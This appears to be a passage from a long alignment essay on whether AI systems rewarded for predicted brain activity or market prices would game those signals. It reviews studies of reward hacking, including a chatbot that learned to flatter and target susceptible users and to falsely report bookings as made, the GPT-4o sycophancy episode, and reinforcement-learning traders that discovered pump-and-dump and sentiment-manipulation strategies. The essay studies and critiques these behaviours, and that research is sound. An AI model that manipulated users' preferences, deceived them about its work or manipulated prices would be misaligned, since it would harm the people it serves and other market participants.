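In *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested whether predicted brain activity shows which moments of a video people rewatch. They call their model TRIBE, the name of TRIBE v2's predecessor, but they also mention that the released model files are TRIBE v2's, so their result may concern the newer model.

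They used the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, including music, talks, comedy and lessons. For each second, they combined the predicted activity P at all V points on the brain's surface into one number:

e = √(ΣP² / V)

Squaring removes the sign, so a large drop in activity counts as much as a large rise. An AI rewarded for this number could raise it by suppressing activity in some regions.

Sahu and Pandey compared the number with YouTube's record of which parts of each video viewers replayed most. They first removed the overall trend from both, because viewers often replay openings and predicted activity tends to change in a regular way over a clip. They did the same with two much simpler measures.

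| Measure | Average correlation with replays |
|---|---|
| Predicted brain activity | 0.058 |
| Loudness | 0.040 |
| Movement in the picture | −0.061 |

The correlation for brain activity was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15) or from the correlation for loudness. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about three times as likely if there was no relationship as under the alternative hypothesis. Sahu and Pandey could not rule out a weak correlation of around 0.1, but they argue one above about 0.14 is unlikely. Analysing only particular parts of the brain's surface, such as visual areas or frontal regions linked to value, did not improve the result.

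In one analysis, Sahu and Pandey trained software to predict replays from the whole pattern of predicted brain activity. On videos it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with actual replays, but the average replay curve of the other videos gave the same figure without using brain activity. When they removed the trend more carefully, the correlation fell to 0.14, and the software's predictions matched other videos' replays just as well. A company that skipped these checks could easily conclude that it had a working measure of engagement. Sahu and Pandey warn against using brain encoding models to measure engagement, which they call a growing practice.

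The study also has serious limits. The model covers only the surface of the brain, so it leaves out the nucleus accumbens, which Genevsky and colleagues' forecasts depended on. Those forecasts were also for whole clips and projects, not moments within a video. Sahu and Pandey tried to rank whole videos and found no significant relationship with views or likes, but every video in their sample was already popular. Replays are an imperfect measure, since people may replay a moment because they missed a word.

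The result is therefore weak evidence against neuroforecasting in general, but it is a good reason not to use this particular number as an AI's objective. An AI could probably raise the number fairly easily, and there is little sign that doing so would give people anything they wanted.

### From seeing to valuing

These experiments mostly steered the parts of the brain that process what people see. They show that software can find pictures that excite a chosen neuron, activate a face region or bring an EEG response closer to a target. None shows large or lasting control over what a person values. The amygdala lies deeper in the brain and is more closely involved in emotion. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes how researchers generated pictures to activate models of the amygdala, but such pictures might be either delightful or frightening.

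An AI may not need such precise control to earn reward from a signal linked to valuation. An app could show more of the ordinary clips that already produce high accumbens activity. It is less clear how long this would work on the same viewer. Some of the neurons in Ponce and colleagues' experiments responded less to the same ordinary pictures as a session went on, and a person might similarly tire of a favourite kind of clip. The picture experiments measured responses within seconds, so we can't infer from them what months of optimised clips would do to someone's moods or tastes.

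## Can an AI raise the signal by changing the person?

If an AI has to find a new picture for every burst of brain activity, it might do better to change the person so that their brain responds strongly to something easy to supply. In the extreme case, the AI would stimulate the brain directly, as researchers have done in rats since the 1950s and doctors have done in some patients.

### Rats and a patient with electrodes

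According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot where it had last received a pulse of current to its brain. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported that such pulses worked as a reward.

In later experiments, rats could switch on the current themselves by pressing a pedal. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that when the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With the electrode in the best place, they pressed it up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to get more brain stimulation,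 and endured far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

The effect depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, deep in the brain, kept pressing the pedal until they were exhausted, while rats with electrodes further forward seemed to have had enough after a while. An AI rewarded for pedal presses would therefore put the electrode in the hypothalamus. The pressing shows that the rats would work for the current, but not that they enjoyed it.

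A person can describe what the stimulation feels like. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to treat chronic pain. She found that the current also produced erotic sensations. According to the paper's account, quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), at worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current. In the last two years, she had frequent attacks of anxiety and did little besides stimulate herself.

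Brain scans showed that stimulation increased her brain's use of glucose and evened out a difference between its two sides. An AI rewarded for an active, balanced brain would have scored well by keeping the current on. This is a single case, and the patient was already in chronic pain, but it shows that a brain signal can improve while the person's life goes badly. She seems to have recognised the problem, since at times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

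### Wanting that keeps growing

Drugs can have similar effects without an electrode. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels, doesn't make ordinary people report more pleasure. When people take amphetamine, the size of the dopamine surge in the accumbens correlates more strongly with their desire for more of the drug than with how much they like it. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, wanting grows as an addiction develops, while liking may stay the same.

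The neuroscientist David Redish proposed a mathematical model of this, summarised in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018). Redish assumed that a drug such as cocaine produces a dopamine surge that learning can't cancel, unlike the prediction error δ from a regular good meal. In a simple version, δ never falls below some amount D, so each dose raises the expectation V by at least ηD, where η is the learning rate. If D is 2 and η is one half, V rises by at least 1 with every dose and never settles.

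An AI rewarded for prediction error could therefore keep getting reward from anything that worked like the drug in Redish's model. That model concerns drugs that act on dopamine directly, and it is an open question whether a video or a conversation could have the same effect.

### Hibbard's happy humans

In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. More intelligent machines would then be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy. These signals are easier to read than brain activity, but the AI has the same reason to interfere with them.

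One of Yudkowsky's two objections in *Magical Categories* was that examples can't fully teach a machine what a smile is. If the machine learns from photographs of smiles and frowns, a rule that counts microscopic models of smiling faces as smiles fits the photographs as well as a rule that excludes them. A superintelligent AI that learned the first rule might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that even simple neural networks can learn to tell tiny smiley faces from human faces.

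Yudkowsky's other objection would apply even if the AI recognised smiles perfectly. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire their faces into a permanent smile.

Hibbard later changed the goal from happiness to long-term life satisfaction, which rules out a fixed grin. But he acknowledged in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012) that the AI could maximise its reward by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument mistaken.

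Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of an AI that earns reward by helping someone, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward comes whether it helps or not. His remedy was to judge the future by the values people have now. The AI would model each person as they are today, run the model through a simulated future, and have it output a score between 0 and 1. Operating on people would no longer raise the score, because the AI would ignore their opinions after the operation.

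### A drug that makes people want only the drug

Suppose an AI gave everyone a drug that removed every desire except the desire for more of the drug. If the drug were cheap to make, the AI could give people everything they wanted. They would say in surveys that they were satisfied, and brain scans might show strong responses to every dose. They would spend all they had on the drug, so the manufacturer's share price would probably rise. Combining these signals would not expose the problem, because all of them would measure what people wanted after taking the drug.

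The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a milder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Someone takes an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, wakes up every morning with a strong desire for another dose, and always gets one. If a good life were just one with many strong desires satisfied, this would be an excellent life. Parfit suggested asking people which life they would prefer as a whole, and most would choose the one without the addiction. But a drug that changed people enough would change that preference too, so their answer would depend on whether they were asked before or after the first dose.

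### Preferences before, during or after

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn this into a formal problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single function R scores each step. Carroll and colleagues write the score as

R_θ(s, a, s′)

where s is the situation, a is the AI's action and s′ is the situation that follows. The new symbol, θ, stands for the person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. It can change at every step, partly because of what the AI does. Two states of mind may score the same step differently, so the designers have to decide which one counts.

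For example, a video app chooses one clip for a viewer on each of two evenings. The viewer likes documentaries and dislikes gambling streams, but watching one gambling stream changes those tastes by the next evening.

| | Original tastes | Changed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4 | 1 |
| Gambling stream | −2 | 12 |

The best plan depends on whose tastes score the two evenings.

| Tastes used for scoring | Documentary twice | Gambling stream twice |
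|---|---|---|
| Before: the original tastes | 8 | −4 |
| During: the tastes on each evening | 8 | 10 |
| After: the tastes at the end | 8 | 24 |

An AI rewarded for live brain activity uses the "during" rule, because each evening's signal comes from the viewer's brain as it is that evening. The AI would therefore choose the gambling streams.

By changing the viewer, the AI loses 6 points on the first evening and gains 8 on every later one. Even if the gain were only 0.1 an evening, the AI would come out ahead after a little more than 60 further evenings, so an app that planned a year ahead would still change the viewer. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for a person who can change once and not change back. If the average score is higher after the change, an AI that scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment will cause the change, provided it plans far enough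 ahead.

Making the AI short-sighted removes that incentive but can create others. For example, an AI that ignores the future will choose clickbait because it attracts attention now, even though it reduces trust later.

The "during" rule also assumes that a 12 from the changed viewer means three times as much as a 4 from the original one. If the changed viewer's scores should count for half, the gambling streams total only 4 points and the documentaries score higher. A scanner can't show which weighting is right, because a stronger response might mean more enjoyment or just a more excitable brain.

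Hibbard's remedy uses the "before" rule, which protects this viewer. But if the viewer already loved gambling streams when the app arrived, the AI would try to preserve that taste, even if the viewer later wanted to stop. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. The "before" rule can also lead an AI to change people. In an example they adapt from Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, but would hate the life if he became one. An AI that followed his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

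Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. One uses the preferences a person would have developed without the AI, so it gives the AI no credit for helping someone do better than that. Another uses a single set of preferences, which somebody has to judge to be correct. They find that each of the eight either rewards unwanted influence in some situations or is so cautious that the AI can hardly do anything.

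### Systems that shifted or singled out their users

Researchers have seen the "during" problem in simulated recommender systems. Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh trained a recommender of political content that learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users clicked more reliably on later ones. Micah Carroll and others also found in 2022 that recommenders trained for long-term engagement could shift simulated users' tastes. The researchers decide how simulated users' tastes respond, so these results show that a recommender can learn to change users when the simulation makes that rewarding, but not how easily real people change.

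Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

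A made-up example shows why this gets more thumbs-ups. Out of 1,000 users, 20 are susceptible. Ordinary users give a thumbs-up to sensible advice 70% of the time and to harmful encouragement 10% of the time. For susceptible users, the figures are 20% and 90%.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up from 980 ordinary users | From 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone sensibly | 686 | 4 | 690 |
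| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 686 | 18 | 704 |

The chatbot gains only 2% by targeting susceptible users, and a company might mistake that for ordinary progress. To target these users, the chatbot has to identify them. Williams and colleagues supplied descriptions of each user's character that hinted at gullibility or independence, but they report that the chatbot could still target people without being told who was gullible. They note that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, which makes raters harder to target individually. If users wore EEG headsets, the AI could learn from the same recordings both how well it was doing and who was easiest to influence.

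The usual safeguards didn't work well. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. In another setting, where the chatbot tried to book tickets for users and the booking system failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When a second model was used to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot began talking users out of making the trip. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

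This is mostly evidence that a chatbot can find susceptible people, not that it can create them. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when Williams and colleagues tried longer ones. In the setting that came closest to changing someone, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave the chatbot better ratings afterwards, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, and they tested no real users.

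A related case with real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people too much. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed this had helped weaken the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The episode suggests ratings from real users can favour flattery, but it doesn't show that the chatbot changed what anyone wanted.

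### Teaching, therapy and friendship

The numbers in the two-evening example could stay the same if the gambling streams were operas. The viewer would dislike the first opera and love the second, and might always be grateful to the app. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, in which an AI turns a man into a conspiracy theorist. The influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematics. Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want all the time, and a tutoring or therapy system that did not change its users would be useless.

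Carroll and colleagues suggest allowing influence that is *unambiguously desirable*. The AI may change someone only if the person would rate the result at least as highly as having no AI, whatever state of mind they could end up in. Helping someone get over a fear of flying would probably pass, since the person wants it beforehand and is glad of it afterwards. The gambling streams fail because the original viewer scores them at −4 instead of 8, but the operas fail for the same reason. Treating an addiction may fail too, if the addicted person would rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues accept that in many cases the AI could follow this rule only by doing nothing.

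Other tests are less strict, but each of them gets some cases wrong:

- **Consent beforehand** rules out the drug that makes people want only the drug. It would also rule out much of what friends do for each other, since nobody agrees in advance to how a friendship will change them.
- **Approval afterwards** allows friendship, but it also allows the drug.
- **Openness** asks whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which fits the chatbot that lied about bookings. But the woman with the electrode knew exactly what it did and still couldn't stop.
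- **The ability to reconsider** asks whether the person can still weigh up the change and reverse it. This handles both the electrode and the drug well, although parents bring up children in ways that nobody can fully reverse.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll and others, 2023) also considers the system's incentives and intent. Intent is difficult to establish, partly because the reasoning a model writes out may not reflect how it reaches its answer. When Williams and colleagues let their chatbot write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Incentives are easier to examine. A friend who takes someone to the opera will usually stop if the person keeps hating it, and would worry if the person began to neglect everything else. An AI rewarded for brain activity would choose between opera and gambling by how much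 activity each produced, and would have no incentive to prevent such neglect unless the activity fell.

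## Can an AI raise a market signal by trading?

An AI rewarded for a market price can try to raise it by buying, whereas an AI rewarded for brain activity has to do something to a person. A purchase usually pushes the price up a little, partly because other traders suspect that the buyer knows something they don't, and a sale pushes it down. Economists call this effect *price impact*.

How an AI uses price impact depends on what its designers reward. A company might reward its AI for the *level* of a price, such as the company's share price, because it treats the price as a measure of how well it serves people. An investment fund would reward *profit*. An AI rewarded for the price level can lose money on every trade and still increase its reward, whereas an AI rewarded for profit has to recover from other traders what it spends on moving the price.

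### An AI paid for a higher price

Suppose that each share the AI buys lifts the price by L dollars, and that the AI earns w dollars for every dollar the price has risen when its designers check it. Buying q shares earns a reward of wLq. Each share costs slightly more than the last, so the AI pays an average of Lq/2 above the starting price. If the price later falls back to where it began, the AI has overpaid by Lq²/2 in total, which leaves

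wLq − Lq²/2

This is highest when q = w, and the price is then too high by Lw.

With w = 10,000 and L = 0.0001, the AI buys 10,000 shares and lifts the price by $1. It loses $5,000 on the shares and receives $10,000 in reward, although nothing about the company has changed. In a thinner market, where each share moves the price ten times as far, the AI still buys 10,000 shares but lifts the price by $10, and its net gain is ten times as large.

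Only the trading loss stops the AI from buying more. If its designers rewarded it for a higher price and ignored the loss, it would buy until it ran out of money. It would do the same if the price stayed up, because it would then have a paper profit on its shares as well as the reward.

The same incentive exists wherever someone's income depends on a *benchmark*, a published price or rate used to calculate what the parties to a contract owe each other. These contracts are often worth far more than the trades that determine the benchmark, which corresponds to a large w. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a market in which one trader stood to gain from moving a benchmark, using either simple strategies or ones learned through reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly from the benchmark, likely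 at the expense of whoever held the other side of the contracts. This is only a simulation, but it matches the example above.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

There is also evidence from a real market. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin in the last few seconds to try to push the price above its starting level. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) looked for such trades on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, whose price closely follows the one that settles the contract. The paper doesn't identify any of the traders as AIs.

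After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the final ten seconds grew by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was close to even, which is when a small price move is most likely to decide it. In those cases, about a quarter of the late price movement disappeared within another ten seconds, whereas the effect of real news should have lasted longer.

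Dai and colleagues then classified as manipulated the tenth of windows with the heaviest final trading relative to the rest of the window. A side that the market gave at least a 90% chance normally lost 1% of the time, but such a side lost 34% of the time when late trading in a window classified as manipulated ran against it. Part of that difference probably comes from how they chose the windows, because last-minute news also causes heavy trading and upsets. They also identified 821 traders as likely manipulators based on their profits, which totalled $8.2 million over two months, but some may just have been lucky.

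A rule change provides better evidence. In August 2026, Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, and it soon set the averaging period to the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moves the settlement price only a sixth as far. In the share example, this is like dividing w by six, which cuts the price error to a sixth and the AI's net gain to one thirty-sixth. After the change, the signs of manipulation largely disappeared. Using the same method, Dai and colleagues had identified 921 accounts that made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change. In the 79 days after it, those accounts made $8,000. A fall this large is hard to explain by chance, even though any group chosen for its past profits will tend to do worse later.

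### Buying slowly and selling fast

An AI rewarded for profit has to sell what it bought, and selling pushes the price back down. If price impact is proportional to the size of a trade, the two effects cancel out and the AI is left with its trading costs. But large trades may move prices by less than their size would suggest. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market in which buying v shares in one step permanently raises the price by

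f(v) = θv^δ

and selling v shares lowers it by the same amount. With δ = 1, impact is proportional to size. They set δ to 0.1, so an order ten times as large moves the price only about 26% further. Many small purchases therefore raise the price by much more than a few large sales lower it.

Large orders have a cost, though. An order for v shares goes through at a price that is worse by κv. Suppose the AI buys α shares in each of the first n steps, out of T steps in all, and then sells everything in equal amounts, β = nα/(T − n) per step. Its expected profit is

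(nα/2) [(n + 1) f(α) − (T − n − 1) f(β)] − κ [nα² + (T − n) β²]

The first part is what it gains from moving the price, and the second is the cost of its orders. With Tsaknaki and colleagues' settings of T = 21, θ = 0.0001 and κ = 0.0003, the best plan of this kind buys for 18 steps and sells for three.

| | Buying | Selling |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 18 | 3 |
| Shares per step | 0.18 | 1.10 |
| Total shares | 3.30 | 3.30 |
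| Lasting change in price | +0.0015 | −0.0003 |

The AI gains about 0.0023 from moving the price and pays about 0.0013 in costs, which leaves a profit of 0.0010. If impact were proportional to size and the other settings stayed the same, every strategy that bought shares and sold them again would lose money, and this one would lose about 0.0011.

### When the learning agent made money

Tsaknaki and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent without giving it these formulas. Its only inputs were the time, the price and the number of shares it held. After 500 practice runs, it had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one, since the rules required it to finish with no shares.

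They compared the agent with two methods that used the correct form of the market model. The first was the two-speed plan above, calculated with the true settings. The second estimated the settings from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, then searched for the best strategy. The table shows average profits at three levels of *volatility*, the size of random price movements.

| Volatility | Learning agent | Two-speed plan | Settings estimated from 500 orders | Settings estimated from 5,000 orders |
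|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | 0.0032 | −0.59 | −0.41 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | −0.26 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | 0.0013 | −0.11 | 0.0013 |

The agent's profit was statistically significant at the two lower levels (p = 0.01 and p = 0.001) but not at the highest (p = 0.40). The highest level is the most realistic, because the researchers derived it from Microsoft's shares. At that level, random movements in a typical run change the two-speed plan's result by about 140 times its average profit, so it would take more than 70,000 runs to distinguish the profit from luck.

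According to the training formula in the paper, the agent also earned reward for buying shares, as if buying brought in money. An agent rewarded this way that has to sell at the end will buy first and sell later, whether or not this is profitable. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign so that the reward matched the real cash flow, the agent learned to sell first. That can be just as profitable in this market, but they don't report its profits. The experiment therefore shows that the learned strategy made money in quiet markets, but leaves some doubt about whether the agent learned it because it made money.

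It is also unclear how often real markets offer this opportunity. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite evidence that the immediate impact of a single trade grows less than proportionally with its size. Their strategy works only if the *lasting* impact does too. If most of the impact of a small purchase faded within minutes, buying slowly would achieve much less.

### Other simulated manipulators

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) simulated a market with 900 ordinary traders. Some of their orders depended on what the share was really worth, and some on whether the price had recently been rising. The AI had 800 chances to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A *genetic algorithm*, which keeps the most successful candidates and produces new ones by mixing and altering them, searched for the most profitable sequence of these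 choices. It tried 10,000 sequences in each of 1,500 generations, which required 15 million market simulations.

In the winning sequence, the AI bought heavily at the start. Trend-following traders then joined in and kept the price rising after the AI slowed its buying, and the AI sold to them at the higher price. This is a *pump and dump*, which is illegal in many countries. Mizuta had not given the AI any trading strategy to start from.

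When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that the AI's trades could not move, the AI just bought shares while they were cheap. Developers often train trading systems on records of past prices, which the system's trades cannot move either. Alpha-R1, the language model that learned to choose trading indicators from historical returns, therefore could not have learned to manipulate prices during its training. A system that keeps learning after it starts trading with real money could.

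Mizuta ran the search only once, and the ordinary traders used the same random numbers in every simulation. The AI could therefore fit its schedule of trades to that one market, which is much easier than manipulating a market it has never seen. The experiment shows that a search for profit can end in manipulation, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) simulated one large institution among 20,000 small investors who tend to buy when the price has been rising. Price impact grew with the square root of the amount traded. A small neural network controlled the institution, and an evolutionary search adjusted the network to increase the final return.

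The network learned to repeat a cycle of about 222 trading days. It bought shares for about 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for about 38 days to push the price up, and then sold gradually for about 130 days before starting again. Over 2,000 trading days it completed 8 to 11 cycles and earned an average of 37.7%, or roughly 4% a year, while buying and holding the shares lost 33.4%. In a simplified mathematical version of the market, sustained cycles disappeared when a trade's effect on the price was proportional to its size. They continued when the small investors' herding was removed, so how price impact varies with trade size seems to matter more than herding.

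Several features of the simulation made manipulation easier. The institution started with enough money to buy a quarter of the freely traded shares, and buying from itself pushed the price up. The training also included a bonus for completing cycles. When Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of the institution's trades with itself, the return was about 40%, and a network trained without the bonus still completed 6 to 11 cycles. But they did not include a rival institution that could learn the pattern and sell just before the manipulator did.

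### Trading and posting at the same time

An AI that can write can also move prices through what it posts. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) combined a reinforcement learning trader with the language model Llama 3.2 in a simulated exchange that replayed real Nasdaq orders. At each step, the trader chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative a social media post about the company should be. Llama then wrote the post. A second trader, which followed fixed rules, read a sample of posts and bought or sold according to their tone.

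The learning trader's only instruction was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it had no information about what its second choice controlled. Across eight shares and one fund, the learning trader made an average of about $533 a day when the other trader could not see its posts and about $803 when the other trader could. Profits were higher with visible posts for seven of the nine.

Byrd concludes that the trader learned to manipulate the tone of its posts, but the evidence is weaker than the 50% increase suggests. Average profits on a single share often varied by well over $1,000 from one trial to another, and Byrd gives no significance test. The second trader lost only about $2 a day more than before, so nearly all of the extra $270 must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the replayed orders, which could not react to anything, or partly from chance. Byrd also tested the trader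 on the same hour of trading used to train it. Even so, a trader that controls a social media account has an obvious reason to manipulate its posts, and real readers may be easier to influence than a program that scores their tone.

### How a manipulator can improve a price

Hanson, who proposed futarchy, answers worries about manipulation by arguing that a manipulator can make market prices more accurate. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) analyses a market in which one trader wants the price close to a particular target, whatever the truth is. The other traders know that the manipulator exists but are uncertain about the target.

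In this model, the manipulator's *average* target has no effect on the price. If everyone expects an AI to buy 10,000 shares regardless of any news, the other traders learn nothing from its purchases and have no reason to raise the price. The AI might still have to keep buying, because the other traders would take a pause as bad news and the price would fall.

Uncertainty about a manipulator's target price can make the market price *more* accurate. When a manipulator pushes a price to the wrong level, anyone who knows the right one can profit by trading against them. *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes manipulators as in effect noise traders, people whose trades have nothing to do with what an asset is worth. The more noise traders there are to profit from, the more reason other people have to become well informed.

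The model builds on earlier work by the economist Albert Kyle. In the simplest version of Kyle's model, one trader learns what a share is really worth and trades on it once. That trader expects to earn

σ_v σ_u / 2

where σ_v is the typical uncertainty about the share's value and σ_u is the typical size of everyone else's unpredictable trades. If σ_v is 20 cents and σ_u is 1,000 shares, the information is worth $100. If it costs $150 to find out, nobody bothers, and the price stays wrong by about 20 cents. Now a manipulator arrives whose unpredictable orders raise σ_u to 2,000. The information is worth $200, so somebody pays for it, and by trading on it cuts the typical error to about 14 cents.

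All of that improvement comes from the extra research. If somebody had already been doing the research, the typical error would have been 14 cents both before and after the manipulator arrived.

### Laboratory and field tests

Laboratory evidence on manipulation is mixed. In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter found that other traders expected manipulators to place biased orders and allowed for them, so prices stayed about as accurate as before. This supports the claim that manipulation need not do harm, but not the stronger claim that it helps. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. Seeing the price significantly improved their forecasts. Traders who stood to gain from influencing the forecasts tried to move prices. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*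 (2011), Deck, Lin and Porter presented laboratory evidence that these markets are not robust to manipulation. Porter worked on all three experiments, so the disagreement is not simply between rival research groups.

In early field tests, attempts to manipulate prices seemed to have only brief effects. The economist Colin Camerer placed large random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied attempts to manipulate American election markets and made 15 bets of their own on the 2000 presidential election. They found that prices soon recovered.

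In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran a much larger test on Manifold, a website where users mostly bet for charity and reputation. They randomly divided 817 markets into three groups. They bet enough to raise the price by five percentage points in one group and to lower it by five points in another, and they left the third alone. Prices moved back towards their old values, quickly in the first week and more slowly afterwards, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. A follow-up in markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

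Markets resisted manipulation better if they had more traders and more activity, or if another website offered a forecast of the same event. Horse races have many of these advantages. Bettors have seen thousands of races and may largely agree on what the odds should be, and the result is known within minutes. On a new question, traders may treat the price as evidence, so someone who would have guessed 50% may see 55% and wonder what the other traders know. Rasooly and Rozzi think the effects of their small bets may have lasted partly because the new prices still looked plausible.

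Neither this experiment nor the racetrack bets directly test Hanson and Oprea's argument, because the traders did not know that anyone was manipulating the price. An AI that hides what it is rewarded for would put other traders in the same position.

### When nobody corrects the price

People will correct a price only if it is worth their time. On Manifold, a program sells both "yes" and "no" shares in each event. If it holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of "yes" is n/(n + y). After a purchase, the program adjusts its holdings so that y times n stays the same. In the table, the program starts with 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%, and the true chance is also assumed to be 50%.

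| Price pushed to | Amount spent | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 106 | 5 |
| 70% | 528 | 91 |
| 90% | 2,000 | 667 |

A trader who pushes the price back to 50% expects to gain what the manipulator loses. That is 667 units after a push to 90%, which should attract attention, but only 5 units after a push to 55%. The trader also has to work out first that 50% is right. All the amounts in the table would be ten times as large if the program held ten times as many shares. An AI whose objective is the price in a small market could therefore keep that price a few points too high for a long time without making it worthwhile for anyone to correct it.

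Traders also need enough money to counter the AI's trades. In the share example, an AI that bought 10,000 shares at about $50 each would spend about half a million dollars. Someone who knew the price was $1 too high would need to sell a similar number of shares, and might have to wait months for the price to fall. A prediction market eventually settles, but a share has no date on which everyone learns what it was worth. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prediction markets comes from exchanges that limited each person to a few thousand dollars. It simulates what happens when a biased trader with much more money bets among people who partly follow the price. An AI that earns its reward outside the market has a reason to keep trading despite losses that would drive other traders out.

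Finally, the manipulator's motive may be hard to detect. Bitcoin market makers can learn to be suspicious of purchases just before a bet settles, but they can't tell which come from people with a bet to win. In Dai and colleagues' model, they discount all late purchases, including those of an informed trader. The price then reveals less about Bitcoin's value, which is the opposite of Hanson and Oprea's result. Both can be right, because the Bitcoin model has only one informed trader, manipulation doesn't attract more, and five minutes leaves hardly any time for new research. An AI could create similar conditions by splitting its purchases among many accounts and timing them to follow real news, when other traders would expect people to buy.

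## Does a market forecast stay informative once decisions depend on it?

An AI can change what market prices mean without trading. Suppose a city tells an AI to build a bus lane if decision markets favour it. Bets on the bus lane option count only if the AI builds the lane, so traders have to estimate how well the city will do in that case. That depends on what led to the decision as well as on the lane's effects. The same would be true of Hanson's futarchy if an AI carried out whichever policies the prices favoured.

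### How a conditional price works

Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, show how to get such a forecast from simple contracts. In one example, a general wants to know whether moving troops would make war more likely. An exchange splits a dollar into four contracts, one for each combination of war or peace and the troops moving or staying. Only the contract that matches events pays out.

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the troops move costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if they move and war follows costs 6 cents. The forecast chance of war if they move is 6/30, or 20%. If the matching contracts for staying cost 70 cents and 7 cents, the forecast chance of war if they stay is 10%, and the general would seem wise to leave the troops where they are. A market that instead refunds bets on any option not chosen gives the same kind of forecast.

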